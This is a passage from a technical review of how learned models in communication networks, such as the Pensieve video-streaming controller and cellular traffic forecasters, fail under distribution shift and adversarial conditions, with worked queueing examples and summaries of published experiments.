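# Learned Models in Communication Networks Under Unfamiliar Conditions: Failures and Attacks

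## What learned models do in networks and why they fail outside their training data

A communication network carries data between devices such as computers and phones. The sending device splits the data into packets, small blocks that each carry their destination address. The packets of one exchange, such as a video stream or a file download, make up a flow. Routers forward packets over links, which are cables, optical fibres or radio connections that can each carry only a certain number of bits per second. When packets reach a link faster than it can send them on, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the router drops any more that arrive.

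At least one link in a mobile network is a radio link between a phone and a base station, a fixed site that serves the phones in the surrounding area, or cell. The radio channel is the path between the two, including everything that happens to a signal on the way. The signal weakens with distance, bounces off buildings and mixes with other transmissions. A few metres of movement can change the channel drastically.

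Learned models are now used in communication networks for prediction and control. In prediction, a model estimates the next hour's traffic in a cell, the delay on a path, the bits in a noisy radio signal, or whether a flow belongs to an attack. In control, the model's output is an action, such as setting the quality of the next piece of video, a sending rate or a route. Errors in control also affect the model's later inputs, because its actions change the network.

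Learned models are appealing partly because networks, unlike fluids or electromagnetic fields, have no exact governing equations. Formulas for queues rest on simplified assumptions about traffic, and simulating every packet takes a great deal of computing. *From Simulation to Deep Learning* (Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in wired networks, deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) have predicted performance more accurately than the formulas since 2018, with similar or less computation. Many learned models still fail outside the laboratory. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) attributes this to biased data collection, narrow coverage of operating conditions and changes in the data.

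Ordinary testing can miss a model's failures outside its training data. For *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023), Palaios, Vielhaus and colleagues drove four cars more than 3,000 km through a mobile test network near Nuremberg and trained models to predict throughput, the rate at which data gets through. They found that splitting the measurements at random into training and test sets could overstate performance more than twofold. Readings taken a moment apart on the same road are nearly alike, so a random split tests a model on near-copies of its training data.

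### How conditions can differ from the training data

Write x for what a model reads and y for the right answer. The training distribution is the mix of conditions, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. It has two parts: how often each x occurs, written P(x), and how likely each answer is for a given x, written P(y|x). A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the conditions the model meets in use. Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, distinguish four cases:

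- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A model that predicts delay from load has learned from ordinary weekdays, and then a concert fills the cell. Each load still causes the delay it always caused, but the loads are now ones the training data hardly contained.
- Prior-probability shift: the mix of answers P(y) changes, while the inputs that go with each answer look as before. An intrusion detector has learned from traffic in which one flow in a hundred was an attack. During a hostile campaign it is one in three, and an alarm threshold that suited rare attacks lets too many through.
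- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. A fault slows a link from 1,000 packets a second to 700. The same 600 packets a second arrive, but the delay they suffer is different.
- Dataset shift: both change. Tziouvaras and colleagues studied a system that works out a device's position from the strength of the radio signals it receives. After deployment, devices turn up at positions absent from the training data, and their readings partly overlap with those of familiar positions.

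The type of shift depends on the model's inputs. If link speed is one of them, slowing the link causes a covariate shift, and a model trained on links of many speeds may handle it.

Strictly, concept drift is a concept shift that happens over time. Many papers use the phrase for any shift over time, and some call a covariate shift "virtual drift" and a concept shift "real drift". A model's performance usually declines without warning under these shifts. Tziouvaras and colleagues stress that a deployed model gives no error signal, because the right answers arrive late or never.

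An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those in the training data, and extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range that those data cover. Extrapolation can fail badly even for a single queue.

### A queue at 95% load

Take a link that sends 1,000 packets a second. In the simplest model of queueing theory, where packets arrive at random, take random times to send and can wait in a queue of any length, the mean delay is

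delay = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

At 10% load, or 100 packets a second, this gives a delay of 1/900 of a second, or 1.11 ms. At 60% load it gives 1/400 of a second, or 2.5 ms. Suppose a model has data only from loads in that range and fits a straight line through the two end points. Inside the range it is accurate, with a largest error of 0.28 ms at 40% load. At 95% load it predicts about 3.5 ms, but the true delay is 1/50 of a second, or 20 ms.

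Fitting the data more closely would not have helped much. A curve that matched the true delay exactly up to 60% load, then continued in a straight line with the slope it had at 60%, would reach only 4.7 ms at 95% load.

A second queue is identical to the first except that it holds at most 20 packets and drops any that arrive when it is full. The table gives mean delays in milliseconds for the packets that get through.

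| Load | Unlimited queue | Queue of 20 packets | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.94 |
| 60% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 4.77 | 3.06 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 10.2 | 3.6 |

Up to 60% load the two queues differ by less than a thousandth of a millisecond. At 95% one delay is more than twice the other. This is an instance of a general problem that Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, treat formally: infinitely many processes agree within a training range, to any chosen tolerance, and diverge arbitrarily outside it. They prove that, when the data come from one of two such processes, no test on data from inside the range can pick the right one with a guaranteed probability above

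Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where n is the number of measurements, ε the typical difference between the processes inside the range, σ the size of the random measurement noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For the two queues, with a million measurements spread evenly between 10% and 60% load and a noise of 1 ms, the ceiling is about 52%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. A thousand measurements at 80% load, where the delays differ by 0.23 ms, would settle the matter almost certainly. Data from just beyond the old range are worth far more than additional data from inside it.

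The alternative is to use knowledge from outside the data. If the straight-line model takes 1/(1 − load) as its input instead of the load, a line through the same two points predicts exactly 20 ms at 95% load. That is right for the unlimited queue and wrong for the queue of 20 packets, so somebody has to know which queue the network has.

Aguilar and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on a sine wave. They trained two identical neural networks on one stretch of it, giving one the raw position and the other the position's sine and cosine. Both had an error of 0.3% inside that stretch. Beyond it, the error was 156% for the network given the raw position and still 0.3% for the other. The same change of input reduced the error of a large pretrained model for tabular data from 226% to 0.1%, with no change to its weights. These results bear on the proposal to improve generalisation in networking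 with "network foundation models", which are first trained on large amounts of unlabelled traffic. Pretraining on more traffic helps outside the familiar range only if it supplies the right structure.

### Why neural networks give confident answers far from their data

A neural network is far more flexible than a straight line, but it may behave like one outside its training data. Each of its layers forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The most common such function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a network of ReLUs is a function made of flat pieces joined together. Training fits these pieces to the data, but beyond the data the outermost pieces continue indefinitely with the same slope. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) identifies this as the source of confident and badly wrong predictions.

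In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin, and that the deviation from this line shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. The proof assumes an idealised network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. So a ReLU network trained on delays between 10% and 60% load will probably make much the same mistake at 95% load as the two-point line.

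They also show that a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data cover every direction. Real measurements often leave some directions out. If heavy load and weak signal never occurred together in the training data, the model's predictions for that combination are unreliable, even though the data include each condition separately.

In *Two Applications of Deep Learning in the Physical Layer of Communication Systems*, Björnson and Giselsson (2020) trained a neural network to identify which of four radio signals a transmitter had sent. The signals are four points evenly spaced on a circle in a plane, and noise shifts the point that the receiver sees. For this kind of noise, the best rule is to choose the nearest of the four points, which divides the plane into four equal quarters. They trained the network on 40,000 noisy examples and then mapped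 its decisions over a much larger part of the plane. Within the square that held the training examples, the network's decision regions resembled the four quarters. Outside the square, they were lopsided, and the network assigned large areas to the wrong signal.

The network's error rate was still almost the same as the best rule's, because nearly all received signals fall inside the square. The few that land outside do little harm, since radio systems are designed to handle errors and resend lost data. Björnson and Giselsson add that adversaries can exploit atypical signals to jam a receiver more efficiently.

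A classifier of this sort usually also outputs a confidence, a share of 100% for each possible answer. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input to a ReLU classifier is multiplied by a growing number, the confidence in one class tends to 100%, even though the input moves far from the training data. This happens because the input eventually stays within one outermost flat piece, where the score of each class changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Packet counts come close to that, but a cell's load does not, because it stops at 100%.

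However, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks with many inputs on eight image and text datasets and found that, except on adversarial inputs, predictions usually drifted towards one constant as the test data grew less like the training data. This constant was close to the best answer a model could give without using the input, which for a classifier is a cautious prediction near the overall frequency of each class. They attribute the drift to weaker signals inside the network for unfamiliar inputs, which leave the constant terms to determine the output.

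None of those datasets came from a communication network, where predicting a constant is not always cautious. For the queue, with training loads spread evenly from 10% to 60%, the best constant is the mean delay of 1.6 ms. At 95% load, a forecaster that fell back on that constant would have a larger error than the straight line.

### Why training on the average neglects rare events

One could hope to avoid extrapolation by training on everything that might happen, rare events included. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, argue that the usual objective of training leaves almost no reason to prepare for such events. (A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio.) Training looks for the model settings θ with the smallest average loss, or risk:

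R(θ) = ∫ L(ω, θ) P(dω)

Here ω is one possible situation, L is the loss the model incurs in it, and P gives the probabilities of situations. Let D be a rare event with probability ε. The risk then splits into two parts:

R(θ) = (1 − ε) × (average loss outside D) + ε × (average loss inside D)

As ε shrinks, so does the second part, and training gains less from reducing it. Matthiesen and colleagues state that the contribution of D goes to zero in proportion to ε.

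The linear rate requires only that the average loss inside the event D stay bounded as D becomes rarer, even if the loss has no upper limit elsewhere. Their proof ensures this by keeping the pattern of losses inside D fixed and scaling down only D's probability. Their stated condition, that the overall average loss is finite, guarantees that D's contribution vanishes as D shrinks, but it is too weak to guarantee the linear rate. For example, suppose ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss is 1/(2√ω), which averages 1, and D is the event that ω is below ε. D then contributes √ε, so an event with a probability of one in a million accounts for a thousandth of the average loss.

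Rarer loads can cause much longer delays. In the unlimited queue, for example, delay rises from 20 ms at 95% load to 100 ms at 99%. Even so, rare loads can add little to a model's average loss. Suppose the queue spends one minute a year at 95% load and the rest of the time evenly spread between 10% and 60%. The straight-line model's squared error is about 273 ms² in that minute and averages 0.04 ms² the rest of the time. Weighted by its probability, the minute adds about 1.3% to the average loss. Making the ordinary errors 2% smaller would therefore reduce the average loss more than predicting that minute perfectly.

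Matthiesen and colleagues argue that giving rare events extra weight in training works only for events that appear in the training data. Nobody can weight an event that is unforeseen and whose probability can't be calculated, so they favour models that keep learning while in use. However, their argument is about what training rewards, and a model may do well in situations that training did not reward. The line in 1/(1 − load), for example, is right at 95% load even though its training data included no such load. Matthiesen and colleagues concede a similar point, noting that large language models handle unfamiliar inputs better than statistical learning theory can explain.

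### When an attacker picks the conditions

The unfamiliar conditions described so far arise by chance, but an attacker can create them deliberately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack changes the inputs of a deployed model so that it gives a wrong output, often through an adversarial perturbation, a small alteration chosen to cause the error. For example, an attacker might pad the packets of a malicious flow until a detector classifies it as harmless. A poisoning attack corrupts the data used to train or retrain a model. For example, an attacker might send odd traffic for weeks while the operator records what "normal" traffic looks like.

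Attackers also differ in what they know, from full access to the model and its data (a white-box attack) to little more than being able to send it inputs (a black-box attack). In networks, what they can change also matters. Feature-level manipulation alters a model's input values directly, for instance in a stored measurement report. Environment-level manipulation alters the network conditions that produce those values, for instance by sending extra traffic.

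The risk formula averages over conditions, so a low risk does not protect a model against an attacker. When conditions arise by chance, a disastrous situation adds to the risk only in proportion to its probability ε. An attacker instead looks for the worst situation they can create, however rarely it would occur naturally. If an attacker can send enough traffic to hold the link at 95% load for an afternoon, the straight line is wrong by 16.5 ms for the whole afternoon, even if its yearly average error is excellent. Attackers are limited by the conditions they can create, since filling a link takes capacity and some conditions, such as an unusual radio channel, may be hard to produce on purpose.

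Adversarial perturbations can also succeed under familiar conditions, on inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones. Whether unfamiliar conditions make attacks worse is an open question. They might do so in four ways, each of which needs evidence.

1. The attacker creates the unfamiliar condition. Jamming with atypical signals is the simplest example. The claim has force only if the learned model suffers more than a simple rule would under the same traffic or interference, since flooding a link hurts every method of running it.

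2. A model already off its data is easier to fool. If its decision regions are arbitrary out there, a small push may carry an input across a boundary. If Kang and colleagues' constant takes over instead, the output may hardly respond to the input, and the push may do less. Some evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) covers detectors of malicious Android apps from 2008 to 2020, and accuracy under attack fell as the gap between training year and test year grew. Accuracy without any attack fell too, and the attacks' success rate rose only in some set-ups. For intrusion detection in networks, *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (2024) describes it as unknown whether the two together do more harm or less. A fair test has to compare how much damage the same perturbation adds on familiar and on unfamiliar data.

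3. Natural change hides manipulation. An operator who expects traffic to drift may put a falling detection rate down to new apps or new users. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, found in intrusion detection and Android malware detection that methods built to spot only drift, or only adversarial samples, were insufficient to spot the other.

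4. The defences become targets. An operator who worries about unfamiliar conditions will retrain the model on recent data, run an OOD detector beside it (a check that flags inputs unlike the training data) and keep a fallback, a simpler and better understood rule that takes over when the model looks unreliable. Retraining gives a poisoner a fresh opening. Common drift detectors have blind spots, and *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows how to construct streams of data that drift without setting them off. The reverse is possible too: an attacker who can trip the detector at will can keep the network on its fallback rule, at whatever cost in speed or capacity that rule brings.

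## Video streaming: a learned controller on unfamiliar networks

Video streaming makes a good first case because researchers have compared a learned controller with simple rules for the same task, both in simulation and with real viewers, and have also tried switching from one to the other. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk in several versions with different bitrates (bits per second of video), from small and blurred to large and sharp. Before each download, an adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses which version to fetch. Downloaded chunks wait in a buffer on the viewer's device, and playback removes one second of video from the buffer every second. If the buffer runs empty, the video stalls, or freezes, until the next chunk arrives.

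Suppose each chunk lasts four seconds and comes in six bitrates between 0.3 and 4.3 megabits per second (Mbps), and the connection carries 2 Mbps. A chunk at the top bitrate is 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to arrive, so a player with six seconds in its buffer stalls for 2.6 seconds. A chunk at 0.75 Mbps takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, and the buffer grows to 8.5 seconds. Choosing a bitrate is difficult because the throughput of the next few seconds is unknown.

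Researchers often grade the algorithms with a quality-of-experience (QoE) score. For a video of N chunks,

QoE = Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n in Mbps, Tₙ is the stalling time it causes in seconds, and the last sum penalises jumps in quality. With μ = 4.3, a common choice, one second of stalling cancels everything a chunk at the top bitrate earns. In the example, the top bitrate would score about −6.9 and the lower one 0.75, before any penalty for a jump.

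The buffer-based rule does not forecast throughput. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, set it up with a reserve of five seconds and a cushion of ten. Below five seconds of buffer the player fetches the lowest bitrate, above fifteen it fetches the highest, and in between the bitrate rises with the buffer. If the chosen bitrate is too high for the network, the buffer shrinks, which lowers the next choice. The rule depends on very few assumptions about the network. For example, with five seconds in the buffer and the lowest bitrate, the player stalls only if throughput falls below 0.24 Mbps.

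Model predictive control, a more elaborate family of algorithms, forecasts throughput from the last few chunks and plans the bitrates of the next five or so to maximise the score. It works well when the forecast is accurate.

### How Pensieve learned to choose

Pensieve, a system by Mao and colleagues, replaces these rules with a neural network. The network takes in the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the sizes of the available versions of the next chunk, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the bitrate of the last chunk. It outputs a probability for each bitrate.

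The network learns its weights through reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries different actions and training makes those that bring more reward more likely. The reward for each chunk is its contribution to the QoE score. Training on real downloads would have been slow, so it ran in a simulator. For each chunk, the simulator computes the download time from the chunk's size and a recorded throughput trace, subtracts that time from the buffer, adds the chunk's playing time and logs any stall. It simulates 100 hours of video in 10 minutes.

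A second network estimates the value V(s) of a situation s, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ = 0.99 per chunk. When the agent chooses bitrate a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, the advantage of the choice is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is positive if the choice turned out better than expected. Training then adjusts the weights θ of the deciding network:

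θ ← θ + α · A · ∇log π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and α is the step size. Choices with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. An extra term, large at first, keeps the agent's choices varied so that it tries enough alternatives.

Pensieve's training traces came from US home broadband and from 3G phones travelling through Norway. Mao and colleagues kept only traces that averaged less than 6 Mbps and stayed above 0.2 Mbps. On traces held out for testing, Pensieve's average quality of experience (QoE) was 12% to 25% above that of the best existing algorithm. A version trained only on synthetic traces also beat the existing algorithms on both real datasets. Mao and colleagues concluded that an imperfect simulator is good enough if training covers a wide variety of conditions.

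The held-out mobile traces were less new than "held-out" suggests. The 1,000 mobile traces, each over five minutes long, came from sliding a window across 30 minutes of measurements, and the test set was a random fifth of the whole collection. Windows cut this way overlap heavily, so nearly every mobile test trace would have shared most of its data with some training trace. Palaios and colleagues found the same problem in their vehicle measurements. The result with synthetic training data does not have this weakness.

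### The Puffer experiment

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested Pensieve on the public internet. They ran Puffer, a free website that streamed six television channels from a server at Stanford, and assigned each viewing session at random to one of five algorithms without telling the viewer which. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019. Its analysis covers 13.1 years of video, sent in 637,189 streams to 54,612 internet addresses.

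Besides Pensieve and the buffer-based rule, the trial included Fugu, the team's own system, and two versions of model predictive control, one of which used deliberately cautious forecasts. The table gives the share of viewing time lost to stalls, the picture quality (how closely the compressed picture matches the original, in decibels) and how much that quality varied from chunk to chunk.

| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
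|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| Predictive control | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| Buffer-based rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| Cautious predictive control | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Pensieve's advantage over the buffer-based rule had disappeared. It delivered a worse picture and stalled slightly less, but the difference in stalls is too small to mean much. Only 4% of the streams stalled, and even with two and a half years of video per algorithm, the 95% confidence intervals for time stalled extended 13% to 21% on either side of the average. The table is somewhat unfair to Pensieve, whose training rewarded bitrate, while the other four algorithms used picture quality. But the buffer-based rule also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve.

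Fugu uses machine learning only to predict download times. A neural network estimates how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, as probabilities over 21 ranges of time, and a conventional planner uses these to choose the next five chunks. The network is trained on the actual download times of Puffer's viewers over the previous 14 days, which Yan and colleagues call learning in situ, or in place. When the network gave only its single best guess instead of probabilities, video was stalled for five times as large a share of the time.

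They also trained a copy of Fugu on a test bench that replayed the US broadband traces, much as earlier work had done, and served it to real viewers in early 2019. They called its performance "horrible" compared with every other algorithm on the site. This is the clearest evidence in the study, because the two copies of Fugu had the same design but different training data.

### Why training in place helped

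Pensieve may have performed poorly on Puffer partly because the broadband traces used to train it had a markedly different range of throughputs from Puffer's. In January 2020, Yan and colleagues trained a new Pensieve on traces from Puffer's own sessions and compared it with the original, the buffer-based rule and Fugu over 244,028 streams. The new version improved on the original but was still significantly worse than the buffer-based rule and Fugu, so the difference in traces does not fully explain Pensieve's poor performance.

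The rest may be due to what a replayed trace omits. It records throughput, but not changing delays, competing traffic or the effect of chunk size on throughput. Pensieve's simulator assumes that a chunk of any size gets the trace's full throughput. On a 6 Mbps test link, Mao and colleagues had found that small chunks got noticeably less unless the researchers switched off a server setting that makes a sender start slowly again after a pause. In the terms of the previous section, new traces correct the covariate shift between simulator and internet, but a concept shift remains because the same choice in the same situation has a different result on the internet than in the simulator.

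Fugu doesn't need a simulator because it learns to predict download times from recorded data, and the true time for each chunk is known within seconds. Reinforcement learning needs an environment that responds to its choices. Real viewers could provide one, but the results would be so noisy that learning would be extremely slow. Yan and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of video.

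Fugu retrained its neural network every day, but versions left unchanged since February, March, April and May 2019 did just as well in a comparison across 490,596 streams that ran until January 2020. Puffer's conditions may have changed little in that time. All the data come from one server in one university data centre, and Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether Fugu would work elsewhere, or whether a new user on an unfamiliar network might send it "into a tailspin".

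### Worse than choosing at random

To test Pensieve on networks that differed from its training network, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used six sets of throughput traces: one from 3G phones in Norway, one from 4G phones in Belgium, and four synthetic sets with values drawn independently from standard probability distributions. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six in an emulated network.

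Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule whenever the training and test traces came from the same set, but usually lost to it when they came from different sets. When trained on the Belgian traces or on one of the synthetic sets, it beat the rule on unfamiliar traces in only one case, and in some cases it scored far below a policy that picks every bitrate at random.

These shifts are severe. Two of the synthetic sets have the same average throughput, but one has three times the spread of the other, and a third set has a quarter of that average. Past throughput also becomes less useful for prediction. On a bus, a slow chunk often means the signal will still be weak for the next one. In the synthetic traces, each value is independent of the one before, so a slow chunk is almost no help in predicting the next. The controller may therefore need to act differently on the same eight throughputs.

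Because QoE scores can be negative and vary between datasets, Rotman and colleagues put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − random) / (buffer-based − random)

On the normalised scale, the random policy scores 0 and the buffer-based rule scores 1. If their raw scores on a dataset are −2 and 1, an algorithm with a raw score of −5 gets a normalised score of −1. Normalising divides by the gap between the two raw scores, so it exaggerates differences on datasets where the buffer-based rule barely beats random choice. Averages over many datasets can therefore depend on a few extreme cases, and the median is a safer guide.

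### Three signals for switching to the simple rule

Rotman and colleagues proposed to keep Pensieve and hand over to the buffer-based rule when Pensieve looks unreliable. They compared three warning signals, each of which watches a different part of the system:

- Novelty detection watches the inputs. After each chunk, the detector takes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughputs. It feeds the most recent pairs of these numbers (five for the real traces, 30 for the synthetic ones) to a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that has learned a boundary around most of the training data. The rule takes over after three consecutive readings outside the boundary.
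- An agent ensemble watches the choices. Five copies of Pensieve, trained alike from different random starting weights, each give their probabilities for the next bitrate. The signal drops the two copies furthest from the average and adds up how far the other three differ from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.
- A value ensemble watches the forecasts of reward. Only one agent makes the choices, but five value networks estimate its future reward. The signal again drops the two furthest from the average and adds up the distances of the rest.

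For the two ensembles, the rule takes over when the variance of the signal over the last five chunks exceeds a threshold several times in a row. This is an odd choice, because variance measures how much the disagreement fluctuates, so five copies that disagreed strongly but steadily would never trigger the switch.

If the threshold is too low, the system drops Pensieve on familiar networks where Pensieve is better, and if it is too high, the system keeps Pensieve where it fails. To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues set the ensembles' thresholds so that all three systems did equally well on familiar traces. On those traces, the three systems did worse than plain Pensieve but better than the buffer-based rule.

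They then tested all 30 combinations in which the training and test sets differed. Each of the three systems had a better mean, median and worst score than plain Pensieve. Novelty detection had the highest mean and worst-case scores. The value ensemble had the highest individual scores, probably because it can stay with Pensieve on unfamiliar inputs that Pensieve still handles well. The agent ensemble's mean score was below zero, so on average it did worse than picking bitrates at random, although its median was slightly higher than those of the other two.

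Rotman and colleagues suggest that the copies disagreed because there are several good ways to stream a video. One copy might fill the buffer early at low quality while another holds a middling bitrate throughout, so they would disagree even on familiar traces. Matching the other systems on those traces meant setting a threshold that tolerated this disagreement, which also let real problems through. The value networks all evaluate the same agent, so their estimates have no such reason to differ.

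The novelty detector gave the best signal and also took the least computation. It trained in less than eight seconds and took half a millisecond per decision, while each agent in the ensemble took about eight hours to train.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions in 2026

The approach has since spread beyond video. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, in *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure*, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, built a general version: estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, discard the prediction if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and use a fallback. They applied it to three tasks in data centres, none of which involves video, and compared three ways to estimate uncertainty:

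- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and so gives a spread of predictions.
- Conformal prediction puts a range around the model's output, based on its errors on a separate calibration set.
- A distance check measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data.

In the first task, models predicted how much memory traffic a server design would have to handle. An ordinary neural network had an average error of 7% on the server types in its training data and 94% on a new type. The Bayesian network was less accurate on familiar servers, with an error of 8.7%, but its reported uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second on the new type, where its error was 47.7%. When Gohil and colleagues trained it on only two server types, it gave low uncertainties for two others that resembled them, and its errors on those were only about 12%.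 In this task, its uncertainty distinguished new server types that caused large errors from those that did not. When the uncertainty is high, the fallback is a slow simulation or a designer's judgement.

The second task is closer to video, since the model controls a running system. Sinan, an existing learned controller, divides processing power among the parts of a web application. Its training data went up to 150 users. At 200 users, 5% of requests missed their response-time target, and at 450 users more than 22% did. Gohil and colleagues added conformal prediction, and when a prediction's range was wider than 15% of the predicted value, they rejected it and a simple rule based on processor load took over. This reduced missed targets by 2% to 11% with a similar amount of processing power. A more cautious rule, applied all the time, missed the fewest targets but used up to three times as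 much processing power.

Conformal ranges are less reliable outside the calibration data, where their guarantee no longer holds. The version used with Sinan gives more weight to calibration examples close to the new input, but it can only reuse errors the model made on the calibration set. For example, if the previous section's straight-line delay model were calibrated between 10% and 60% load, its range at 95% load would extend at most 0.28 ms either side of the prediction, even though the prediction is 16.5 ms too low.

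The third task uses Heimdall, a small neural network that predicts whether a storage drive will answer a request slowly and, if so, redirects the request to a second drive. When a prediction is rejected, the fallback sends the request to both drives and takes the first answer. This is safe, but needless rejections add load. Gohil and colleagues tried two distance checks. The more elaborate one, which allows for correlations between the inputs, rejected 17.25% of predictions, cut the average delay by 18% and cut the delay of the slowest one in a thousand requests by 57%. Plain straight-line distance rejected only 5.22% and cut these delays by 12% and 56%, so rejecting more than three times as many predictions barely helped the slowest requests. Conformal prediction with about 100 calibration examples rejected 99.84% of predictions, which amounts to switching the model off. With about 1,000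 examples it took 500 microseconds, five times as long as a typical storage request.

Needlessly rejecting the learned model on an input worsens performance by the difference between the model and the fallback on that input. In video, this difference is small. Judging by the Puffer averages, if Fugu had handed a random tenth of its viewing time to the buffer-based rule, its time stalled would have risen from 0.13% to about 0.136%. A cautious threshold therefore does little harm in video, but the small difference also limits how much the learned model can improve on the fallback.

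### Searching for the conditions that hurt most

Tests on a handful of datasets can miss the worst conditions. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, used reinforcement learning to look for them. A second agent, the adversary, sets the network conditions while the algorithm under test runs, and tries to make the algorithm perform badly where good performance was possible. Without that last condition, the adversary could simply choose a network too slow for any algorithm. At a steady 0.2 Mbps, even the lowest bitrate in the example above takes six seconds to deliver four seconds of video, so every algorithm stalls and the stall is not evidence of a flaw in any of them. The adversary therefore needs a measure of the best achievable result, and looks for conditions where the algorithm falls furthest short of it.

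Gilad and colleagues applied the framework to video streaming and to congestion control, the rules that set sending rates. They also trained reinforcement-learning controllers on the conditions it generated, to make them more robust. This adds bad conditions to the training distribution, so it can help only with conditions that the adversary can produce. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's successor, which runs real software instead of simulations and deals mainly with congestion control. The successor has a prototype for video, which has to model chunk sizes and the player's behaviour as well as the network.

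A real attacker could carry out a similar environment-level manipulation by sending traffic over the viewer's link. The novelty detector of Rotman and colleagues might not detect it, because it uses only the mean and spread of recent throughputs. An attacker who timed ordinary-looking dips for moments when the buffer was low could therefore hurt Pensieve without producing an unusual reading. An attacker could instead make throughput strange enough to force the fallback, but this would do less harm than it might elsewhere. On Puffer's ordinary traffic, viewers who got the buffer-based rule instead of Fugu lost about two more seconds per hour to stalls.

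## Cellular traffic forecasting when demand changes suddenly

Fugu's prediction of how long a chunk of video will take to arrive can be checked within seconds, but a mobile operator can't check a demand forecast until the forecast period arrives, which may be minutes or half a year away.

Operators forecast key performance indicators (KPIs), the figures they use to monitor a network, such as a cell's load, its throughput or the share of calls that drop. *Cellular Predictions on the Move* (Vesselinova and Ilmonen, 2026) describes three time scales for these forecasts. Forecasts hours ahead help an operator decide where to place computing and network resources, those tens of minutes ahead help it scale those resources up or down, and those seconds to a couple of minutes ahead help it share radio capacity. Operators also need forecasts months ahead to decide on new equipment. If these are too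 high, the operator buys equipment it doesn't need, and if they are too low, the network becomes congested.

### Four years of data from one carrier

*LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021, extended until its publication in 2023) used a major US carrier's daily records from January 2018 to March 2022. The records cover a large city and its surroundings, with 224 KPIs for each base station. One dataset covers the same 412 base stations throughout, and the other covers the whole network as it grew to 898. The models forecast six of the KPIs 180 days ahead, because operators need at least that long to plan and build extra capacity.

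Liu and colleagues measured error as the root mean squared error divided by the range of the KPI, and considered values below 0.1 very good. They trained models on data up to 1 July 2018 and left them unchanged after that. For the volume of downloaded data, the error jumped in April 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown, and recovered later that year. From March 2021 it rose slowly to another peak in January 2022. Decision trees, a nearest-neighbour method and a neural network all showed this pattern, regardless of how much training data they had.

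From 15 March to 1 November 2020, the model greatly overestimated traffic at base stations that had been busy before the lockdown. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because people were staying at home and using their broadband connections. Forecast errors for other KPIs followed different patterns. Errors for the peak number of active users were largest in 2019, when some records were lost, and forecasts of dropped calls improved after April 2020.

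### How LEAF responds to a break

LEAF (Local Error Approximation of Features) works with any forecasting model and has three steps: detection, explanation and retraining.

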